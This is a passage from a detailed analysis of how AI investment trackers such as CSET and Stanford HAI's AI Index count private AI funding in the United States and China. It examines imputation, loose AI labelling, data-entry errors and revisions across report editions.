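The most thorough recount came in September 2020, when Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang published *Tracking AI Investment* for CSET. They took data on deals made from 2015 to 2019 from Crunchbase and Refinitiv, a financial data company, and identified AI companies by searching business descriptions for AI keywords and keyword combinations. They counted venture capital, private equity (investment funds that usually buy into more mature companies) and takeovers. They included state-owned companies that were not listed on a stock exchange.

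Arnold and colleagues gave two totals for each country. The first includes only disclosed amounts. The second adds an estimate for each deal recorded without a price. According to the documentation for CSET's Country Activity Tracker, the estimate is the median amount for deals at a similar stage in the same country and year.

Suppose the data contain six early rounds in China in 2019. Five have amounts, of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $40 million, and the sixth has none. CSET would enter the middle value, $3 million, for the sixth. The average would be higher, at $10.2 million, because of the $40 million round.

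This estimate will be too low if some of the undisclosed deals are huge, because a median does not reflect rare huge deals. But it could also be too high, because the typical undisclosed deal is probably smaller than the typical disclosed one. Retterath and Braun's comparison of databases suggests that companies are more likely to announce a large sum than a small one.

Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, an article by Arnold, gives both totals for 2019:

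| 2019 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed investment | $25.2bn | $5.4bn | 4.6 |
| Added by imputation | $22.3bn | $1.7bn | 13.0 |
| Estimated total | $47.5bn | $7.2bn | 6.6 |
| Number of deals | 1,412 | 297 | 4.8 |

Imputation widened the American lead because it added 89 per cent to the American total and only 32 per cent to the Chinese one. There were 4.8 times as many American deals as Chinese ones, so if both countries' companies had withheld amounts equally often, and those deals had been the same size, imputation would have added about 4.8 times as much to the American total. It added 13 times as much. The American data therefore had a larger share of deals without a disclosed amount, higher estimates for those deals, or both.

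Takeovers probably explain much of the difference. They are often large, and the buyer often keeps the price private. With only moderate confidence, CSET estimated that takeovers outside China may have been worth more than venture capital from 2015 to 2019, once it included estimates for undisclosed prices.

### What imputation cannot repair

Imputation can only fill in missing amounts for deals already in the database, so a round that neither Crunchbase nor Refinitiv recorded counts as zero in both of CSET's totals.

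Imputing missing amounts can make a comparison worse. Suppose two countries each have 100 rounds of $10 million, of which 60 have disclosed amounts. The database contains all of country A's rounds but is missing 30 of country B's 40 rounds without disclosed amounts. Counting only disclosed amounts, each country has $600 million, so the totals are too low but the ratio is right. After imputation, A has $1 billion and B has $700 million, although both actually have $1 billion.

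The 2019 figures suggest that something like this may have happened with China. Of the ten countries in the Brookings article, only Singapore's total rose by a smaller percentage than China's after imputation. Germany's and India's totals more than doubled, and Japan's tripled. Chinese startups may announce amounts more often, which would fit China Money Network's remark about exaggeration. Or American databases may record Chinese deals mainly when the company publicises the sum, and leave out undisclosed deals entirely. CSET's figures are consistent with either explanation.

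Neither undisclosed deal amounts nor gaps in the databases would change the ranking for 2019. If we include CSET's imputed amounts for China but not for the United States, the American lead is still 3.5 to 1. On disclosed amounts, even if the databases had recorded all American investment, China would have been level only if they had recorded about 22% of Chinese investment. Arnold and colleagues had moderate to high confidence that the United States had the largest market.

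### Takeovers and the American lead

Including takeovers significantly reduces China's share of AI investment, according to CSET. It suggests this may be partly because Chinese restrictions on foreign investment make it harder for foreign companies to buy Chinese startups. Takeover money does not reach the startups themselves, so CSET's ratios probably overstate how much more American AI companies had to spend than Chinese ones.

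CB Insights, which excludes takeovers, found nearly the same result for 2019. It gave the United States 64 per cent of the $26.6 billion raised worldwide and China 11 per cent, a ratio of 5.8 to 1. So the American lead that year did not depend on takeovers.

### Who was ahead in 2017

CSET found that disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell to near its 2015 level. In the Brookings article, Arnold suggests that this boom prompted many media claims that China was surpassing the United States.

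Investors in China noticed the change too. The KrASIA article quotes Chris Lai, a partner at the Beijing firm Shunwei Capital, as saying that investors had become much more cautious since sensing a bubble in the second half of 2018. The number of Chinese deals kept growing, however. CSET counted more than four times as many in 2019 as in 2015, although the money invested had grown by only 71 per cent. A few companies still received much of that money. Megvii and Horizon Robotics together raised $1.35 billion in 2019, nearly half of CB Insights' total for China.

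CSET's main comparison is for 2019 and leaves open which country was ahead in 2017, but its figures allow a rough estimate of Chinese investment that year. Disclosed investment in China was $5.4 billion in 2019, 71 per cent more than in 2015, which puts the 2015 total at about $3.2 billion. Investment in 2017 was five times the 2015 level, or about $16 billion, which is more than twice what CB Insights counted. CSET found that Chinese AI investment was concentrated in transportation, security, and arts and leisure, so large internet companies such as Didi may account for some of the difference.

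The American figure for 2017 can be estimated from the total for 2015 to 2019. Security and biometrics companies in the United States attracted $6.1 billion of disclosed investment over those years, or 7 per cent of the American total, which was therefore about $87 billion. Subtracting $8.6 billion for 2015 and $25.2 billion for 2019 leaves about $53 billion for 2016 to 2018, or about $18 billion a year. Because the 7 per cent is rounded, the yearly average could be anywhere from $16 billion to $20 billion.

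If American investment grew steadily, the 2017 figure was near that average, and the two countries were roughly level on disclosed amounts. The American side of this estimate includes more takeovers than the Chinese side, so Chinese AI companies may have raised more new money than American ones in 2017, at least if the definition of an AI company is broad enough to include companies like ByteDance. Under a narrower definition, the United States was probably still ahead.

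## What was counted as AI investment in 2022

We can still only infer whether CB Insights counted ByteDance in 2017. The AI Index's 2022 figures are easier to check, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* lists the largest rounds behind its totals. It puts private AI investment that year at $91.9 billion worldwide, with $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, an American lead of 3.5 to 1.

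Stanford HAI counts 11 rounds of more than $500 million, and its tables name all of them.

| Company | Country | Amount, $bn | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAC Aion | China | 2.54 | Makes electric cars |
| Idience | South Korea | 2.15 | Develops cancer drugs |
| Uali | Argentina | 1.50 | Inspects energy sites with drones |
| Anduril | United States | 1.50 | Makes military and border surveillance equipment |
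| Celonis | Germany | 1.22 | Analyses companies' business data |
| GAC Aion | China | 1.11 | Makes electric cars |
| Faire | United States | 0.82 | Runs an online wholesale marketplace |
| Contentsquare | France | 0.60 | Analyses how people use websites |
| Anthropic | United States | 0.58 | Develops AI models |
| ESWIN | China | 0.58 | Designs chips |
| RELEX | Finland | 0.57 | Sells planning software to retailers |

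Anthropic is the only company on the list whose main business is developing AI models, and its round ties for ninth place. The amounts listed for Idience and Uali are far too high.

### Four rounds by two car makers

GAC Aion is the electric car business of GAC, a state-owned car maker in Guangzhou. Hozon, another Chinese maker of electric cars, appears further down the Chinese list with rounds of $440 million and $320 million. The four rounds add up to $4.41 billion, a third of China's total. Without them, China's total falls to $9.0 billion, and the ratio of American to Chinese investment rises from 3.5 to 5.3.

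A rule that excludes car makers should be equally strict with American companies. Faire runs a marketplace where independent shops buy stock from small brands. It may well use machine learning to recommend products, but so do most large online shops. Anduril has a stronger case for being counted, because its drones and surveillance towers rely on software that detects and tracks objects. A rule that counted only companies selling AI itself would probably exclude both and lower the American total by $2.32 billion.

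The American list also includes a $400 million round for JingChi, the former name of WeRide, a self-driving company headquartered in Guangzhou. By the usual headquarters rule, the round should count as Chinese investment. The company started in Silicon Valley in 2017, so Quid may have kept an old address or filed the round under an American subsidiary.

| Treatment | United States, $bn | China, $bn | Ratio |
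|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 47.4 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| Leave out GAC Aion and Hozon | 47.4 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Leave out Faire and Anduril too | 45.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Also move JingChi to China | 44.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Keep the car makers, but leave out Faire and Anduril and move JingChi | 44.6 | 13.8 | 3.2 |

The last row is the most favourable to China and applies a double standard, but the United States still leads by a factor of more than three.

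The lists name each country's five largest rounds, which make up 37 per cent of Chinese investment but only 8 per cent of American investment. The strict rule in the table can therefore be applied to a much larger share of the Chinese total. To bring the ratio of American to Chinese investment back to 3.5, the rule would have to remove $15.6 billion from the American total. Faire and Anduril account for $2.3 billion of that, and the rest would have to come from hundreds of smaller rounds that Stanford HAI doesn't name.

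Dropping the five largest rounds in each country avoids having to judge whether each was an AI investment. That leaves $43.7 billion in the United States and $8.4 billion in China, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. If the AI label is wrong equally often among the remaining rounds in both countries, the errors cancel and the American lead stays at about five to one. If smaller American companies use the word "AI" more freely than Chinese ones, the true lead is narrower.

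Car makers can distort a trend as well. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that private AI investment in China fell 44 per cent from 2022 to 2023, to $7.8 billion, which implies about $13.9 billion for 2022. Without the GAC Aion and Hozon rounds, the 2022 figure would be about $9.5 billion and the fall 18 per cent, assuming the 2023 total includes no car makers. More than half of the published fall may therefore come from two car companies that raised a lot of money in one year, rather than from a collapse in Chinese AI funding.

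### How a car maker gets an AI label

For the 2023 edition, Quid's keyword search of company descriptions and websites found about 7,500 companies above the $1.5 million minimum. An algorithm then kept the 7,000 it scored as most relevant. A car maker whose website advertises an "AI cockpit" can easily pass the keyword search, and the algorithm removed only about one company in 15.

This procedure doesn't account for the whole dataset. For the same ten years, Stanford HAI counts more than 9,200 newly funded AI companies in the 15 leading countries alone. Unless that count includes some companies more than once, at least 2,200 of them were not among the 7,000.

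Quid also gives each company one or more industry tags, some of them strange. Hozon's tags are data management, cybersecurity and "sales enablement" (software that helps salespeople), but not cars. ESWIN, the chip company, has tags for advertising and sales as well as semiconductors. Quid may be matching words in a company's description without weighing how much of the business they refer to.

Other datasets that use keywords and industry tags have the same weakness. Our World in Data warns that CSET's figures may include companies that few people would think of as AI companies and miss others. In *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), it gives a similar warning about Quid's narrower count of companies that use AI to make text, images or other content.

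There is a good argument for loose rules. Car makers develop driver assistance, speech recognition and factory inspection systems, and some employ large teams of AI researchers. One of the unlabelled companies that Arnold and colleagues found was BAIC BJEV, another maker of electric cars, and a list of companies in China that do AI work should include it. China's industrial companies may also do more of the country's AI development than its startups do, and a strict rule would hide that.

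The case for strict rules is that an investment total counts all the money a company raises, and a car maker spends most of that money on factories, batteries and marketing. GAC Aion's two rounds come to $3.65 billion, more than six times what Anthropic raised in its 2022 round, but that doesn't mean GAC Aion had six times as much to spend on AI.

Both arguments are reasonable, and the real trouble is that the label is all or nothing. Suppose a tracker could count only the share *s* of the car makers' money that paid for AI work. The American lead would then be

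*47.4 ÷ (9.0 + 4.41 × s)*

The lead is 3.5 to 1 if *s* is 1, as in the published figures, 4.7 to 1 if a quarter of the money went to AI, and 5.0 to 1 if a tenth did. Companies rarely publish the breakdown a tracker would need to work out *s*, but *s* is unlikely to be near 1 for a car maker.

### Companies that only claim to use AI

A startup can also be labelled an AI company when AI plays little or no part in its product. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 European startups classified as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40 per cent of them that AI was material to what they offered. In many cases a third-party website, rather than the startup, had applied the label. The startups had little reason to object, since MMC found that those with an AI label raised between 15 and 50 per cent more in a funding round than other software companies.

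The survey is old and counted companies rather than dollars. It covered only Europe, so it can't show whether the label is used more loosely in the United States or in China. If 40 per cent of the American money in 2022 had gone to mislabelled companies, removing it would leave an American total of $28 billion. That would still be twice China's published total, even if every Chinese label were right.

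US authorities have since accused some founders of making false claims about AI. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false statements about its AI. In 2025 authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed purchases by hand while investors believed AI was doing it.

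Both companies belong in a database of funding rounds, because investors did pay for the shares. The two cases involve about $63 million in total, roughly a seventh of one per cent of American private AI investment in 2022. Prosecutors pursue only a few of the companies that exaggerate, so this is a minimum. Even so, the known fraud cases involve far less money than the $4.41 billion whose inclusion depends on whether a car maker counts as an AI company.

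### Amounts that were up to a thousand times too high

The AI Index lists the wrong size for three funding rounds, two from 2022 and one from 2021. These are factual errors, unlike disputes over definitions, which have no single right answer.

Stanford HAI lists a $1.50 billion round for Uali, an Argentine startup. Uali's own profile on the website of Argentina's foreign ministry gives the capital it had raised as "1.5MM" (MM is business shorthand for millions) and values the company at 10 million before the investment. The newspaper El Cronista reported a round of $1.6 million from British funds, the software company Globant and other private investors. Uali had just over 30 employees at the time. The Stanford HAI figure is therefore about a thousand times too high, probably because somebody confused thousands with millions or millions with billions.

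Uali can fairly be called an AI company, since it uses deep learning to spot corrosion on moving turbine blades. Only its investment amount is wrong, but that error put Argentina tenth in Stanford HAI's list for 2022, with $1.52 billion, ahead of Australia, Singapore and Japan. With the correct amount for Uali, Argentina would have about $20 million and drop out of the top 15, where the last country, Finland, has $610 million.

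The South Korean entry, Idience, is bigger and even less plausible. The AI Index lists it at $2.15 billion for 2022, nearly 200 times what the company raised that year. Idience is a subsidiary of the Ildong pharmaceutical group and is developing a drug for stomach, breast and ovarian cancer. According to *Dong-A, Ildong join hands…R&D synergy and resources secured* (Chon, 2024), it raised 15 billion won in 2022, and 65 billion won in all between its founding in 2019 and May 2024. Those sums are about $11 million and $48 million at the exchange rate in BioWorld's *Dong-A ST invests ₩25B in Ildong subsidiary, inks cancer deal*, which converts 25 billion won into $18.45 million.

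The label looks doubtful too. Chon describes a company that takes over drug candidates and runs the clinical trials, and mentions no AI.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists the British self-driving software company Oxbotica among the four largest private investments of 2021, alongside Databricks, Horizon Robotics and Celonis, but gives no amount. Oxbotica announced a $47 million Series B in January 2021, according to *Advising Oxbotica in $47 million Series B investment* (2021), a notice from Taylor Wessing, the law firm that worked on the deal. *Driverless technology leader Oxbotica strikes 47 million deal*, from UKRI, the British government's research funding body, gives the same sum. The company's next round, its Series C, was $140 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Significant scale-up investment for Oxford spinout*.

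Stanford HAI counted 444 rounds of more than $50 million in 2021, so Oxbotica's $47 million round couldn't have ranked higher than 445th. Five rounds that year were above $1 billion. If Oxbotica's was among the top four, Quid must have recorded it at more than $1 billion, over 20 times the true amount. That would be more than a fifth of the British total of $4.65 billion for 2021. The United Kingdom would still have come third without it, because Israel, in fourth place, had $2.4 billion.

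Press coverage protects a database against errors only in rounds that really were large. Idience and Uali raised small rounds that the database wrongly recorded as billion-dollar deals, so no reporter was covering them as large deals.

The errors in the figures for Idience and Uali do not affect the American lead over China, since neither company is in either country. They add about $3.6 billion, or 4 per cent, to the world total. They matter most for countries in the middle of the ranking, where a few hundred million dollars can separate one country from the next.

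### What South Korea made of its figure

The Idience entry accounts for more than two thirds of South Korea's $3.10 billion total for 2022. Replacing it with the actual $11 million lowers the total to $0.96 billion and moves the country from sixth place to twelfth.

Korean researchers and newspapers accepted the published number. 안, 임 and colleagues (2023), in *AI Index 2023 주요 내용과 시사점*, a summary of the AI Index from a South Korean software policy institute, reported that South Korea had risen from tenth to sixth in investment in AI startups. It had actually fallen two places. The Korea Times (2023) complained in an editorial that South Korea had attracted "only $5.5 billion" from 2013 to 2022, far less than the United States, China or the United Kingdom. The corrected sum is about $3.4 billion, which strengthens the editorial's argument.

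The wrong entry for one cancer drug company did more harm when the next year's figures came out. The Asia Business Daily reported that private AI investment in South Korea had halved, from $3.1 billion in 2022 to $1.39 billion in 2023, and linked the decline to the country's poor record in developing AI models and its loss of skilled people. But investment had risen by about 45 per cent from the corrected 2022 figure of $0.96 billion.

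### Whether anyone corrected the entries

The highlights at the start of the 2023 edition's economy chapter list the three largest private rounds of 2022 as GAC Aion, Anduril and Celonis. They omit Idience and Uali, which a table 15 pages later ranks second and joint third. This suggests that somebody involved in the edition had doubts about the data or was working from a different version of it.

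The breakdown by industry omits them too. Quid divides the total into 25 fields and seems to count a round in full under each field it assigns to the company. Uali's tags include drones, but $1.60 billion of the $1.88 billion invested in drones worldwide is American, and the remaining $0.28 billion is too little to include Uali's $1.50 billion. Medical investment outside the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom totals $0.85 billion, less than the $2.15 billion for Idience. GAC Aion's larger round is also missing, since no field in China reaches $2 billion.

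All three companies therefore seem to be in the country totals but not in the industry breakdown. Uali certainly is, because Argentina's $1.52 billion total is impossible without it. GAC Aion and Idience have tags such as "Electric Vehicle" and "Emergency Medicine", which are not among Quid's 25 fields. The tags look more like the categories used by Crunchbase, Quid's secondary source. These entries may have arrived in a batch of extra companies that nobody had sorted or checked in the same way, which would also explain the 2,200 companies beyond the documented 7,000.

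Quid changed at least one large entry for 2021. The 2022 edition lists five rounds above $1 billion for 2021 and the 2023 edition lists only four, although the total number of rounds for that year rose from 2,959 to 4,020. Adding companies can't reduce the number of billion-dollar rounds, so Quid must have removed or lowered one. It may have been Oxbotica's, but Stanford HAI doesn't identify it.

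The false $2.15 billion for Idience apparently stayed in Quid's data. The 2024 edition gives South Korea $7.25 billion for 2013 to 2023. Subtracting $1.39 billion for 2023 leaves $5.86 billion for the earlier years, slightly more than the $5.57 billion in the 2023 edition. If Quid had removed the Idience figure, it would have needed to find about $2.4 billion of other Korean investment to reach that total. The 2024 edition also lists seven billion-dollar rounds in 2022, up from six. Its introduction to the investment figures mentions that Quid adds companies but does not mention corrections to existing entries.

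## How the totals changed in later editions

Each edition of the AI Index gives investment totals for the latest year and earlier years, and the totals for earlier years often differ from those in the previous edition. The table shows the world total for private AI investment, in billions of dollars, as reported in five editions.

| Year of investment | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change, earliest to latest |
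|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46.0 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | +60% |
| 2021 | 93.5 | 125.4 | 132.4 | 145.4 | 145.4 | +55% |
| 2022 | | 91.9 | 103.4 | 113.0 | 113.0 | +23% |
| 2023 | | | 96.0 | 104.3 | 104.3 | +9% |
| 2024 | | | | 150.8 | 151.5 | +0.5% |

No revision has lowered the world total. The first revision raised it by 34 per cent for 2021, 13 per cent for 2022, 9 per cent for 2023 and half a per cent for 2024. The details of the 2026 edition suggest an explanation for the shrinking revisions other than Quid now finding nearly everything the first time, though that is also possible.

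### Late reports and a growing database

A past year's total can grow when a funding round is disclosed late. Suppose Qinghe Routing, the invented lorry software company, doesn't disclose its December 2025 round until it raises money again in 2027. The 2025 total would include that round in the 2028 edition at the earliest.

The other cause is that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, along with their funding rounds from earlier years. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI described a database of more than 6 million companies. A year later it was more than 8 million, an increase of about a third, and the totals for 2020 and 2021 both rose by 34 per cent. The similarity between these increases may be partly chance, because few of the added companies would have been in AI.

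The sizes of the added rounds help distinguish the two causes. Late reports mostly concern small rounds, as Hathaway found in PitchBook's data, but the rounds Quid added for 2021 were not especially small.

| Size of round in 2021 | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 235 | 277 | +42 |
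| $50 million to $100 million | 194 | 277 | +83 |
| Under $50 million | 2,120 | 2,851 | +731 |
| Undisclosed | 395 | 598 | +203 |
| All rounds | 2,959 | 4,020 | +1,061 |

The 2023 edition has 858 more rounds with a known amount than the 2022 edition, and $31.8 billion more investment. That is about $37 million per extra round, almost the same as the 2022 edition's average of $36.5 million. Newspapers usually report a $200 million round within days, so late reporting probably doesn't explain why Quid missed more than 40 rounds of that size. More likely, Quid was not yet tracking the companies or had not yet labeled them as AI.

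The next revision, between the 2023 and 2024 editions, raised the number of rounds recorded for 2022 by 13 per cent. But the number of companies first funded between 2013 and 2022 fell slightly, from 4,643 to 4,612 in the United States and from 1,337 to 1,324 in China. Those counts would have risen if Quid had mainly been adding companies. Most of the new rounds probably belonged to companies it already counted, which is what late reporting would produce.

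The number of companies rose again in the 2025 edition. The American count for 2013 to 2023 went up by 7 per cent and American investment over the same years by 8 per cent, so the added companies were probably the main cause of the higher investment total that time.

### How long the lag lasts

CSET warns of the same problem in its own data. Our World in Data, which republishes CSET's series, says that reporting delays leave counts for recent years incomplete and that the 2026 figure is likely to rise as more deals are reported. That figure is also low because it covers only the months up to April.

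CSET's warning does not give the size of the lag, but Hathaway found that PitchBook's deal counts rose by 11 to 18 per cent in the first year, which provides a comparison. Quid's count of AI rounds rose in the first year by 36 per cent for 2021, 13 per cent for 2022, 9 per cent for 2023 and 0.3 per cent for 2024. Ordinary reporting delays could explain the increases for 2022 and 2023, but the increase for 2021 is too large for that.

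Quid's count of AI funding rounds for 2024 rose suspiciously little, from 3,526 in the 2025 edition to 3,538 in the 2026 edition. It is hard to believe that only 12 rounds worldwide came to light late.

### Years that no longer change

Quid appears to recount only some of the years for each new edition. The world total for 2018 has been $43.1 billion in every edition since 2023. The 2019 total changed only once, from $55.1 billion to $58.2 billion in the 2024 edition. That edition changed the totals for 2019 through 2022, and the 2025 edition changed those for 2020 through 2023. The 2026 edition changed only the 2024 total, and its totals for 2020 through 2023 match the previous edition's to the second decimal place.

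The country totals fit this pattern. The 2026 edition raises the world total for 2024 by $0.69 billion. It also raises the cumulative totals up to 2024 by $0.47 billion for the United States, $0.11 billion for France and $0.10 billion for China, which together account for nearly all of the world increase.

The small revisions in the 2026 edition probably don't mean the data have become more complete. It seems that either Quid stopped recounting the older years or Stanford HAI carried over the old figures, so anything missing from the 2025 edition's totals for 2022 and 2023 is still missing.

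Recounting some years but not others also creates false growth between the last unchanged year and the first recounted one. In the 2024 edition, private investment grew by 10 per cent from 2019 to 2020. In the 2025 edition it grew by 27 per cent, because Quid had raised the 2020 figure by 15 per cent and left the 2019 figure unchanged. Any 2019 funding rounds by the companies Quid added are missing from the series.

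The same problem affects claims about long-run growth. Stanford HAI reports that corporate AI investment, which includes takeovers, has grown about fortyfold since 2013. The 2013 figure of $14.6 billion has not changed since at least the 2023 edition, while later editions have raised the 2021 figure by 31 per cent. If the 2013 figure should also be 31 per cent higher, the growth was about thirtyfold.

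A change in method can also look like a change in the market. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) shows the number of AI funding rounds falling by 11 per cent, from 3,977 in 2023 to 3,526 in 2024. All of the fall was in rounds with no disclosed amount, which dropped from 680 to 207, while rounds with a disclosed amount rose slightly, from 3,297 to 3,319. In earlier editions, between 13 and 19 per cent of rounds had no disclosed amount, but since 2024 the share has been 6 per cent. Quid probably changed how it records these rounds, since companies are unlikely to have become so much more open within a year and the $1.5 million minimum applied throughout.

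### Revisions by country

Stanford HAI also publishes each country's cumulative investment since 2013. Subtracting the newest year from one edition's total gives a figure for the same years as the previous edition's. The 2023 edition lists $248.9 billion for the United States from 2013 to 2022. Subtracting the $47.4 billion for 2022 leaves $201.5 billion for 2013 to 2021, compared with $149.0 billion for those years in the 2022 edition.

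| Years covered | Editions compared | United States, $bn | China, $bn | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–21 | 2022 and 2023 | 149.0 → 201.5 (+35%) | 61.9 → 81.7 (+32%) | 2.41 → 2.47 |
| 2013–22 | 2023 and 2024 | 248.9 → 268.0 (+8%) | 95.1 → 95.9 (+1%) | 2.62 → 2.80 |
| 2013–23 | 2024 and 2025 | 335.2 → 361.8 (+8%) | 103.7 → 110.0 (+6%) | 3.23 → 3.29 |
| 2013–24 | 2025 and 2026 | 470.9 → 471.4 (+0.1%) | 119.3 → 119.4 (+0.1%) | 3.95 → 3.95 |

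In the largest revision, both countries' totals rose by about a third because Quid had missed some of the investment in each. The ratio between the totals hardly changed.

The later revisions changed the ratio between the American and Chinese totals more, as each of the first three raised the American total by a larger percentage. For 2013 to 2022, the American total was 2.62 times the Chinese total in the 2023 edition, 2.80 times in the 2024 edition and about 2.88 times in the 2025 edition, a rise of a tenth in two years. If Quid had been gradually adding Chinese companies it had missed, the ratio would have fallen. Its Chinese data could still be incomplete, because deals that never reach Quid's sources won't appear in later editions either.

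Figures for single years are less stable. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition put American investment in 2022 at 3.5 times China's. The growth rates in the 2024 edition imply a ratio of 4.0, because the American figure for 2022 rose by 16 per cent between the two editions and the Chinese one by 4 per cent. The ratio for 2023 fell. It was 8.7 in the 2024 edition, and the growth rates in the 2025 edition imply about 7.6, because China's figure for that year rose from $7.8 billion to about $9.5 billion.

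Each of these revisions changed the yearly ratio by about 12 per cent. A revision would have to cut the ratio by two thirds to erase even a 3 to 1 lead.

### A revision that went down

Revisions can also lower a country's total, as happened with India. The 2022 edition reported that India had attracted $10.8 billion from 2013 to 2021, level with the United Kingdom. The next edition reported $7.7 billion for 2013 to 2022, including $3.2 billion for 2022. That leaves $4.5 billion for 2013 to 2021, less than half the original figure. India fell from fourth place to sixth between the two editions.

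Over the same revision, the number of Indian companies first funded between 2013 and 2021 rose from 169 to 239, so Quid probably reduced or removed a few very large rounds, or moved the companies that raised them to another country. The $10.8 billion may have contained a mistake like the one for the South Korean drug company Idience, or it may have been reasonable under a looser rule about which companies count as AI.

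Rankings below the top three are therefore much less reliable than the top three themselves. The United States, China and the United Kingdom ranked first, second and third in every edition, for both single years and cumulative totals.

### The fall in new companies

Stanford HAI reported in the chapter highlights of the 2022 edition that the number of newly funded AI companies "continues to drop", from 1,051 in 2019 to 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021. It described 2021 as the third year of decline, even as investment doubled.

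One year later, the 2023 edition gave the number for 2021 as 1,669. It gives no exact number for 2020, but the revised data almost certainly no longer showed a fall from 2020 to 2021. For 2020 to have stayed ahead, its count would have had to rise by more than 900 as well, and the two years together would have gained over 1,800 companies. But Quid added only about 1,700 companies for all nine years from 2013 to 2021 across the 13 countries that both editions list, which make up most of the world total.

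Lags distort the count of newly funded companies most, because a company's first round is usually small and often unannounced. The AI Index's $1.5 million minimum adds another delay. If a startup raises $1 million in 2021 and $5 million in 2023, it doesn't pass the minimum until 2023, so an edition published in 2022 leaves it out even if Quid knew about the first round on the day it closed. Once the startup qualifies, it presumably counts as newly funded in 2021. The count for the most recent year will therefore tend to be too low.

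The count for 2022, by contrast, fell from 1,392 in the 2023 edition to about 1,290, the figure implied by the growth rate in the 2024 edition. Quid may have found earlier rounds for some of the missing companies and moved them to a previous year. But the ten-year totals for the same 13 countries also fell by 76, so most of the missing companies seem to have dropped out of the data.

The number of new companies did fall in 2022, by 17 per cent according to the 2023 edition, but that was the year after the one covered by the "continues to drop" headline. The number has grown every year since, by 41 per cent in 2023, 8 per cent in 2024 and 71 per cent in 2025.

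The counts sometimes differ even within one edition. For 2024, one chart in the 2025 edition gives 1,073 newly funded companies in the United States and 98 in China, and another gives 1,143 and 109.

### Comparing years across editions

The most damaging mistake is to compare one year's figure from an old edition with the next year's from a new one. The private investment totals as first published were $93.5 billion for 2021, $91.9 billion for 2022 and $96.0 billion for 2023, so someone who collected them from three successive reports would conclude that investment had been flat. In the latest edition, the totals for those years are $145.4 billion, $113.0 billion and $104.3 billion, a fall of 28 per cent.

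The effect on a growth rate depends on how complete the two figures are. If the newer year's figure already contains a share *c* of its eventual total, and the older year's figure a share *d*, then

*published ratio = eventual ratio × (c ÷ d)*

where each ratio is the newer year divided by the older one. Treating the 2026 edition as final, the 2023 edition contained 81 per cent of the money for 2022 and 86 per cent of the money for 2021. The eventual ratio is 0.78, a fall of 22 per cent, and the published one was 0.73, a fall of 27 per cent. The 2022 edition contained only 64 per cent of the money for 2021. Using that figure for *d* gives a ratio of 0.98, and the fall almost disappears.

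| Change in world private investment | In the edition that first reported it | In the 2026 edition | Using each year's first published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | −27% | −22% | −2% |
| 2022 to 2023 | −7% | −8% | +4% |
| 2023 to 2024 | +45% | +45% | +57% |

When two years' totals come from the same edition, the direction of change between them has held up each time, and its size has moved by no more than five percentage points. Comparing totals from different editions gave the wrong direction for 2023 and a badly wrong size for the other two years. Counts of new companies have the same problem. The first published counts were 746 for 2021 and 1,392 for 2022, which implies growth of 87 per cent in a year when the number fell.

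### Which headlines held up

Stanford HAI wrote in its summary of the *AI Index* (2024) that private AI investment "has steadily dropped since 2021". This was correct for the two years it covered and remains so after the revisions. Stanford HAI's 2022 headline that investment had more than doubled in 2021 is now slightly wrong, because the increase has been revised from 103 per cent to 97 per cent.

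Headlines about small changes are less reliable. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that private AI investment in China fell by 1.9 per cent in 2024. A tiny revision in the 2026 edition halved the fall to about 0.9 per cent, and another $80 million, the size of one large funding round, would turn it into a rise. If Quid had found as much extra Chinese investment for 2024 as it did for 2023, the 2024 total would be well above the 2023 total. The first published figures, $7.8 billion for 2023 and $9.3 billion for 2024, suggest growth of 20 per cent, but they come from different editions.

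Private investment in China fell sharply in 2023, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Stanford HAI put it at 44 per cent in the 2024 edition. The next edition raised the 2023 figure by 22 per cent and added about $4.7 billion to the total for the years up to 2022, but gave no new figure for 2022 itself. The revised fall is therefore between 32 per cent, if none of the added money belongs to 2022, and 49 per cent, if all of it does.

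The newest growth rate has a different weakness. Until the 2025 edition, reported increases compared a new figure with one that Quid had already revised upwards by 9 per cent or more, so growth tended to look too low. The 128 per cent increase reported for 2025 compares two figures that have had little or no revision. If they are equally incomplete, the growth rate is about right even though both totals are too low. If a later edition raised the 2025 figure by 9 per cent and left 2024 alone, as the pattern of frozen years suggests might happen, the increase would become 148 per cent with no change in actual investment.

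## Chinese funding that the databases miss

Later editions of the AI Index can only add funding rounds that Quid's sources eventually record. Those sources may never record some of the money that goes to Chinese AI companies, and the trackers deliberately exclude other money because it comes from the state, a parent company or a stock exchange. American companies get money in most of these ways too.

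### Western and Chinese counts

Three trackers give similar totals for China in 2025. Stanford HAI has $12.4 billion and the OECD has $13.9 billion. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) gives PitchBook's total as $10.5 billion from 1,013 deals. This agreement doesn't show that any of the trackers is complete, because they could all be missing the same rounds. They also disagree about the trend, with Stanford HAI showing a 32 per cent rise in Chinese funding in 2025 and PitchBook a 5 per cent fall.

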